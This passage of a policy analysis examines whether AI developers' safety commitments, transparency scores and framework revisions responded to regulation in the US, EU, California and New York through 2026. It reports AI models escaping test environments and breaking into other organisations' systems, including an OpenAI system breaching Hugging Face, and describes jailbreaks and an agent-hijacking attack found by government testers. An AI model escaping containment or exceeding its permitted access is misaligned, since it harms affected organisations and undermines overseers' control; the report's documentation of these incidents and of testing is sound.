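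The threat explanation predicts that disclosure would rise under the Biden order and fall after the revocation. Disclosure did both, but the researchers also changed their method each time. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and each company published new information in its report, on an average of 16.6 indicators. This new information accounts for much of the rise.

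*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adapt its indicators as the field changed, but the researchers left only 9 of the 100 unchanged for 2025, and 55 were completely new. Some indicators became harder to meet. For example, a developer could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Anthropic also stopped submitting its own report, so the researchers compiled one. Companies whose reports the researchers compiled scored about half as much as the others, partly because outsiders miss information and partly because secretive companies are less likely to take part.

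The fall in the overall average is also misleading because four companies that joined the index in 2025, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22 points. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49 in 2025. Among those nine, the seven American companies lost little more than one point on average, because IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Mistral fell the most, from 55 to 18.

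A French company's score fell furthest while two American companies improved a lot, which would be odd if the federal retreat were the main cause. IBM had also signed the White House commitments. Wan and colleagues think that scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency. They suggest that business customers give their suppliers more reason to disclose, because these customers take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. That supports the reputation version of the company explanation.

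Much of the information that companies stopped disclosing had little to do with safety. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used, but no longer the number. Publishing such details had not been part of the White House commitments or the Biden order, and Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits and competition over computing power as reasons for secrecy. But companies also stopped disclosing some safety information. OpenAI explained in its GPT-4 system card how it detected misuse and banned repeat offenders, but said much less about enforcement in the o3 card. Thirteen of the 29 points Meta lost were in the part of the index that covers a model's abilities, risks and protections.

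The scores also depended on which model was assessed. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got the point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results alongside the model. Google, in consultation with the researchers, chose Gemini 2.5 as its flagship as of May 2025. xAI submitted no report, and the researchers scored it on Grok 3. Both models came out during months when same-day safety reports were unusually rare. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro on the day of its release that November, so a later choice might have earned it the point.

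Participation is easier to compare than scores because it does not depend on how the researchers mark the answers. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies they approached submitted reports. In late April 2025, three months after the revocation, they approached 23 companies, and seven submitted reports. Microsoft, Nvidia, Apple, Adobe and Cohere were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to other businesses, and a third that it was not an AI developer. Companies that no longer expected regulation had less reason to spend staff time on appearing transparent, so the drop is consistent with the idea that the threat of regulation had motivated companies to take part. But the researchers had also made their questions stricter, and a company that expected a poor score had a reason to decline regardless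 of who was president.

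## Laws in Europe, California and New York that kept up the pressure

Developers still faced the threat of regulation elsewhere after the federal retreat of 2025. The European Union went ahead with binding rules for developers, and California and New York passed laws while the White House was trying to stop states from regulating. A developer that kept publishing safety reports and frameworks may simply have been preparing for requirements that would soon apply to it.

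### The duties and their dates

| Law | Key dates | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most capable models; report serious incidents; protect models from theft | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in force 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report serious incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
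| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; in force 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, including American ones. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that spells out how developers can meet their duties. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the code is not binding. Companies that sign it, however, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still had to obey the Act itself.

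According to extracts quoted by METR, the safety chapter requires signatories to keep a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They must review the framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines, demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale.

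SB 53 followed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 before convening experts to advise on a replacement (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). SB 53 also became milder before it passed, with its maximum penalty falling from $10 million to $1 million. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, some of its duties apply to all frontier developers, while others, including the duty to publish a framework, apply only to large ones.

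SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities, but lets them choose the thresholds. It also provides no systematic way to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the state attorney general's suspicions. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, became public because the group had read OpenAI's system card closely.

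### Updates shortly before a deadline

Several companies published safety documents in the weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's policy for staff who report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy is dated 4 December 2025, and AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) covered its publication two weeks later. On 19 December, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). xAI revised its framework on 30 December, two days before the law took effect.

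Companies released a second cluster of new and revised documents before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework 66 days before that date, xAI revised its framework 33 days before, and Anthropic updated its compliance document nine days before.

A revised framework may not be better than the one it replaced, so the table compares the American companies' revisions from this period using Zhu's counts of changed commitments. The deadline in the first row is the one set by SB 53, and the deadline in the other rows is the start of the Commission's enforcement powers.

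| Framework | Date of revision | Days to the next deadline | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 30 December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | About 180 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy | 24 February 2026 | 159 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Meta | 7 April 2026 | 117 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | 107 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
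| xAI | 30 June 2026 | 33 | 24 | 10 | 10 |

xAI made the two revisions closest to a deadline. In December it mostly added or strengthened commitments. In June it weakened or removed commitments, including its two numerical limits, more than twice as often as it strengthened them. The deadlines seem to have prompted xAI to rewrite its framework without making it consistently stronger.

Meta added far more commitments than any other company, although it had refused to sign the European code. It also changed its policy for models that reached its high-risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". It made these changes almost four months before the European deadline and three months after the Californian one, so it is hard to tell from their timing whether the law caused them.

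A legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a voluntary commitment, as Microsoft's revision shows. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. Its list of changes attributes the new schedule to "regulatory obligations". The European code requires a review at least every twelve months, so Microsoft could have kept the six-month schedule and still complied.

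Across all the revisions Zhu traced, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them before SB 53 took effect, compared with 72% afterwards. Anthropic's voluntary policy contributes heavily to both figures, although by 2026 Anthropic no longer used it to comply with the law. Without that policy, the share falls from about 76% to 60%, as one would expect if the law discouraged companies from weakening the texts it covers. But this is weak evidence, because these last two figures are each based on only five revisions, by partly different companies.

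Model cards are a more direct test because SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety report before or when they release a new frontier model. Most large American developers were already doing this before the law took effect. But half a year after it took effect, Grok 4.5 came out six days before the date on its model card. Unless the company had already published the required information elsewhere, the report was late despite the legal requirement.

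### Anthropic's two safety documents

Anthropic's documents allow the closest comparison between a company's voluntary promises and those it makes under a law. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduced the Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulation. Anthropic kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The table compares the two as they stood in the summer of 2026.

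| | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Form of the thresholds | Descriptions of abilities, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons | Numbered tiers for each risk; automated research is the second tier for sabotage and loss of control |
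| Safeguards | At least ASL-3 protections for models that could help make chemical or biological weapons | A description of Anthropic's approach, with no binding safeguards attached to the tiers, according to the Midas Project |
| Outside checks | Yearly review of procedural commitments by a third party | Supervision by public authorities |
| Cost of a breach | Criticism | Criticism and a possible fine |

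The binding compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for regulators covers more risks than its voluntary policy. GovAI noted that Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and all mention of cyber operations from the voluntary policy when it rewrote it in February 2026. The compliance framework still covered those risks and included a threshold for cyberattacks. A week after the rewrite, Anthropic added the framework's first tiers for harmful manipulation, a risk listed in the European code.

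The voluntary policy covers safeguards in more detail. In it, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones, to control which trusted users are exempt from them, and to pay outsiders who find ways around them. The documents also differ on a set of security promises that Zhu traced from one to the other. In the 2025 version of the voluntary policy, Anthropic expected to have independent experts validate its assessment of threats and audit a sample of its security controls, and to have experts renowned in the industry test its defences. Anthropic removed these promises when it rewrote the policy. The compliance framework still provides for regular tests and independent reviews of security, but it does not specify what the reviewers should examine or how well qualified they should be.

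Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" than the voluntary policy and accuses Anthropic of treating legislation as an exercise in minimising its commitments. She argues that the voluntary policy makes detailed promises nobody can enforce, while the enforceable framework is vague. She expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to satisfy.

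Anthropic says the two documents have different purposes. The voluntary policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law or differs from it. In version 3.0, Anthropic added that it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important instead of expanding it to cover every legal obligation. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds.

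This is a reasonable case for having two documents, but it does not explain why the binding one should be less specific about safeguards. Anthropic could have put its ASL-3 protections in both. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 that September, it argued that the law should require developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards. The most likely reason for leaving detail out is legal caution. Under a binding document, even small breaches like those Anthropic has admitted under its voluntary policy could lead to a fine.

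Putting Anthropic's pause commitment under SB 53 would have made it riskier to break but not much harder to withdraw, so leaving it in a voluntary policy mattered less than the Midas Project's criticism suggests. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 ensured that companies could not quietly abandon their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it dropped the pause commitment from its voluntary policy and published a long explanation. SB 53 would have allowed the same change to a legal framework, as long as Anthropic published the new text and a justification within 30 days. GovAI points out that the old commitment also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

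In July 2026, 16 days after narrowing its voluntary threshold for automated research, Anthropic revised its binding compliance framework to match. Outsiders can read Anthropic's summary of the change but cannot compare the full texts, because the company has removed the three earlier versions of the framework from its website.

### Laws modelled on company practice

Legislators took much of the content of these laws from the companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Lawfare describes SB 53 as formalising what a few developers already did. Anthropic says its own policy helped inform the Californian, New York and European rules. It has an interest in saying so, but it did publish that policy two years before Newsom signed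 SB 53.

These laws can therefore explain why the safeguards they require lasted and spread, but they cannot have created them, although companies may have adopted some because they expected some kind of regulation. SB 53 changed fairly little at Anthropic, which already published model cards and a framework. It probably mattered more at xAI, which was exceeding its own honesty limit only months before the law made such limits enforceable.

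The laws require documents, reports and some form of risk management, and companies have mostly kept publishing documents and reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require a developer to promise a pause, and four leading companies have weakened such promises since the revocation. This pattern suggests that the laws preserved the safeguards they covered. But competition would produce the same pattern, because a report burdens a developer much less than a pause. The two explanations are especially hard to tell apart because legislators mostly succeeded in passing the duties that companies found easy to meet.

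Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are an exception. They cost more than producing a report, and neither state law requires developers to run classifiers or guard against theft to that standard, but Anthropic still promises to keep them. The EU's AI Act gives it some reason to do so, because it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce severe risks and secure the models, though it leaves them considerable freedom in how they do this.

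### Business customers and lawsuits

Business customers also give developers a reason to publish evidence of their precautions, as Wan and colleagues suggested. Anthropic advertises certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and offers companies audit logs, control over who can see their data, and the results of outside security assessments. A bank choosing a supplier has good reason to ask for all this regardless of who is president. But these checks mainly concern management and data protection, so they do little to explain why Anthropic tests whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon.

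Lawsuits have had their clearest effect on the protection of children. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death, sued OpenAI. The company introduced parental controls the following month. Copyright suits, however, may have encouraged secrecy. In its proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) argued that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

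## Federal testing and the return of federal pressure in 2026

Government testing of AI models before release is a voluntary safeguard that continued after federal pressure receded. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to it under Biden in August 2024 and kept participating after the revocation, and three more developers signed agreements in May 2026. In June 2026 federal pressure returned much more harshly, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. If companies had adopted their safeguards out of fear of the federal government, we would expect them to have restored some of the ones they had cut by now.

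### Testing under two administrations

According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to the companies' major new models before and after release. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. NIST presented the tests as building on the Biden order and the White House commitments. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California, so the companies may have hoped that voluntary testing would make a law seem less necessary.

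The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that in the American tests, the model solved 32.5% of 40 public hacking challenges, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. At improving other machine-learning models, it scored 57%, against 48% for the best comparison model, on a scale where 100% was the best human result. It did much worse than human experts on most biology questions, though it sometimes beat them when the testers gave it specialist software.

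The testers also tried publicly known jailbreaks, which bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, though the institutes noted that developers can have other protections. Anthropic received the findings before the release and went ahead with it. The agreement, as NIST described it, did not allow the government to stop a release. That December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking, and software and AI development.

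The institute's work continued after Trump took office. When Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie said the core mission was continuing under a new name. He credited support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public.

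Developers that give CAISI access to their products get security testing in return. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to it in July 2025 and kept testing it after release. Its staff found two flaws that seemed useless to an attacker on their own, then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day.

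The British institute tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse more deeply. From May 2025, OpenAI gave it prototypes of those protections, versions of models without some of their guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI retrained some of its classifiers and changed product settings in response. This is OpenAI's own account, but it includes enough failures to have some credibility.

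By September 2025 the Trump administration was presenting the collaboration as its own policy. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) attributed it to the AI Action Plan, but also said that CAISI had been helping developers for the past year, which means the work dates back to the Biden administration.

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced on 5 May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had also signed testing agreements with CAISI. CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

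| | Agreements of August 2024 | Agreements as of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic and OpenAI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Subject | A range of safety risks | National security |
| Testers | The institute, working with its British counterpart | CAISI and evaluators from across government, in classified settings if needed |
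| Results made public | Detailed findings on two models in late 2024 | A total of more than 40 evaluations; no findings in the announcement |

Federal testers therefore gained wider access. Google, which had given the British institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, now had an agreement for American testing before release. The official scope of testing narrowed, but the 2024 tests had already concentrated on biology, hacking and AI development, so this probably changed little in practice. The public is more likely to have lost information about the results, because some of CAISI's later findings, such as those on GPT-5.3-Codex, have appeared in companies' own documents, where the developer chooses what to include.

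Federal testing survived, which counts against the idea that companies cooperate with the government only when it threatens to regulate them. But this is weak evidence of their convictions, because a developer that lends CAISI a model gets free work from security experts and goodwill from an administration that is also a potential customer, without having to delay its release. Testing also depended on the government keeping the institute open. The three newcomers signed only after a new Anthropic model alarmed officials in April, so they may have been responding to the return of federal pressure rather than cooperating in its absence.

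### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The first heavy federal pressure on AI companies in 2026 was to loosen safeguards. While negotiating a contract for the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic.

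The courts have disagreed about the government's conduct. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September the appeals court upheld the main designation and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

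A company that adopted safeguards mainly to placate the government would probably have given up these two. Anthropic kept them even though doing so hurt it badly, which is some of the best evidence that its leaders believe in at least some of its limits, or think its reputation depends on them. This does not show that they felt the same about every safeguard. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month the dispute broke out.

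The dispute also complicates the idea of regulatory threat, because companies could now expect punishment for a safeguard the administration disliked. A competitor was also ready to take the work. The National (2026) wrote that the White House, despite its commitment to deregulation, had not hesitated to take a regulatory approach to Anthropic.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in discovering them.

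No federal rule required this restriction. Weeks earlier, the White House had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so the threat of federal regulation was close to its lowest point. Anthropic may also have seen that a model too dangerous to release makes good publicity, and it could have faced lawsuits if criminals had used the model. Still, the restriction meant giving up sales of its strongest model.

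The administration's position then changed quickly. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The postponement reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, by then his former AI adviser, and from technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump signed a narrower version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June.

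*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets out a process in which officials develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The public might have to wait longer, since the 30 days come before even this limited release.

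The order gave officials 60 days to design this framework and stated that the section did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. On paper, Trump's order was weaker than Biden's, which had compelled companies to report their training runs and test results. It was also narrower, because the classified tests cover hacking but not biological weapons. But it offered the government access to the models themselves, rather than only information about them.

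### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. It told the company to block every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all customers on 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5.

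The reason for the directive is disputed. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that Amazon had told the administration about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and that the White House feared China could use it. Anthropic said the concern was a possible way around the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

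Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the government was continuing its feud over military uses of Claude and had not been seriously frightened by the model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of Trump, allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The outcome fits a real security concern better than a simple vendetta. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more with the government, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* (2026). He did not make the company give up its limits on military use. Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

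This is the clearest case in which federal pressure led a company to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic had judged its existing protections good enough to release the model, and strengthened them only after losing its two best products for 19 days. Whether the stronger safeguards made much difference to security is less clear because it depends on how serious the jailbreak was.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

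OpenAI delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. On 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying the government had requested this. It also quotes a post in which Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July, and the public got the model the next day.

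According to Altman's post, OpenAI would have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June if it had not received the request. The request delayed general access by 13 days, and the company complied two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

Commentators with very different politics concluded that the voluntary system had become compulsory. On the day of the limited release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system a de facto licensing regime, and the Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion later that summer. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but refused to publish it, so outsiders cannot know what companies must do to get a model approved. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

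Such a policy may frighten companies without telling them which safeguards to adopt. The Biden administration had published its proposed reporting rule for comment, so developers could prepare. In the summer of 2026, developers knew that the government might block a model but had to guess how to prevent this. The safest guess was to strengthen protections against hacking, which both the order and the export controls addressed.

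### The September accord

By the time the administration sought broader promises, several companies had lost control of models during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments. In the best known of these incidents, an OpenAI system breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

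On 29 September the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk of xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The name reflects Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) It asks companies that train and release frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
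2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four points, as Mascellino sets them out, requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or to pause if the controls fail. Unlike the White House commitments of 2023, the accord has no provisions on bias or on labelling AI-generated content, but its provisions on outside audits and board oversight are more specific than anything in those commitments. Microsoft signed in 2023 but not this time, although a photograph from the event in KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to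 Police Itself* shows its chief executive beside Trump.

The accord has no penalties. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement, and that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and continued to oppose federal legislation. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies commit to them regardless. In 2023 the Biden administration had called its commitments a first step towards binding obligations. Companies that signed in 2026 had much less reason than the 2023 signatories to expect that breaking their word would lead to a statute, though they knew that the Commerce Department could act without one.

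Several of the companies were also promising things they already wanted. Two weeks earlier, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body to test models before release. An essay by Demis Hassabis had prompted the talks in July. OpenAI was backing a bill in Congress that would require frontier developers to include outside evaluators in their development process. Amodei had proposed something similar, and Musk wanted companies to test one another's models.

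OpenAI's support for a compulsory scheme fits the competition explanation, since a law would bind its rivals too. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour. She wanted common measurement standards, ways to report failed checks and an obligation to fix what testers find. The accord covers that obligation only through a company's own board and staff.

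### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI made its largest changes in response to its own incidents. On 18 August, after the Hugging Face breach, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training models by rewarding successful behaviour. After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. By then, AI companies' agents had interfered with US government websites and healthcare data, according to an Associated Press article that KQED carried.

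The 11-day pause was short, but it covered training, unlike Anthropic's later pause in general releases. It also came when competition was intense. OpenAI still released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so the pause may have done the company little harm.

OpenAI described the rules that followed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November. Three of them concern different stages of a model's development:

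- **Containment.** Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI uses its strongest models to test the containment continually. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- **Safety cases.** Staff have to make an evidence-based argument that a model is safe, instead of relying only on its test results.
- **Staged review.** A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before release.

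The staged review addresses a weakness in OpenAI's earlier approach, which had let staff use GPT-5.3-Codex without the full set of misalignment protections. A model that escapes during training can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it, so rules about release come too late to prevent that damage. The new review at least makes OpenAI consider the danger before its staff use a model widely.

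There is reason to doubt that OpenAI acted out of conscience alone. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about model security months before the Hugging Face breach. The breach led to a class-action lawsuit in California. If OpenAI already had the warnings but acted only after a public failure, fear of further embarrassment or liability was probably a major motive.

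### Did federal pressure or the incidents come first?

Trump's election caused the federal retreat of 2025. Because the election had nothing to do with what AI models could do, the retreat was a reasonable test of the companies' motives. The return of pressure is a worse test because new models helped to cause it. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the emergence of powerful frontier models was the catalyst for the June order. Companies could see the same dangers as officials, so they might have tightened their safeguards at the same time even if neither had influenced the other. The sequence of events helps to separate the effect of federal pressure from the effect of the new models.

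| Date in 2026 | What the company did | Immediate reason | Federal role |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview | The model's hacking ability | None known |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic withdrew two models and strengthened safeguards | A reported jailbreak | Export controls |
| 26 June to 9 July | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners | A government request | Request and approval |
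| 18 August | OpenAI announced a pause in some training | The Hugging Face breach | No known order |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained internet access | No known order |
| 29 September | Six companies promised audits and board oversight | Incidents and calls for a slower pace | White House accord without penalties |
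| November | OpenAI described its new containment and review rules | The earlier incidents | No known order |

Federal pressure changed what companies did in June, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have restricted its new model without it. In April, the company had acted first, and its announcement helped prompt the government to get involved.

The reasons for OpenAI's decisions from August onwards are more ambiguous, but the incidents are a more likely direct cause than government pressure. OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet after a model had reached it. If the company had mainly been trying to satisfy the June order, it would have concentrated on giving officials early access and on stopping customers from using its models for cyberattacks. The September pause also began nine days before the accord. Fear of the government may still have made OpenAI act faster or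 more publicly. The company might have paused training to avoid the treatment Anthropic had received, and the European Commission had gained the power to fine developers on 2 August.

Federal pressure won the specific restrictions that officials asked for, but there is little sign that companies restored what they had cut during the retreat. The accord did restore a general promise of independent checks, which OpenAI had made optional in April 2025. But most of the new measures dealt with hacking and containment, and none of the four companies that had weakened their pause commitments is known to have restored the old wording. Even at the height of the pressure, some companies were still weakening promises that officials had left alone. xAI dropped both of its numerical safety limits on 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, and eight days later Anthropic made its threshold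 for automated research harder to cross.
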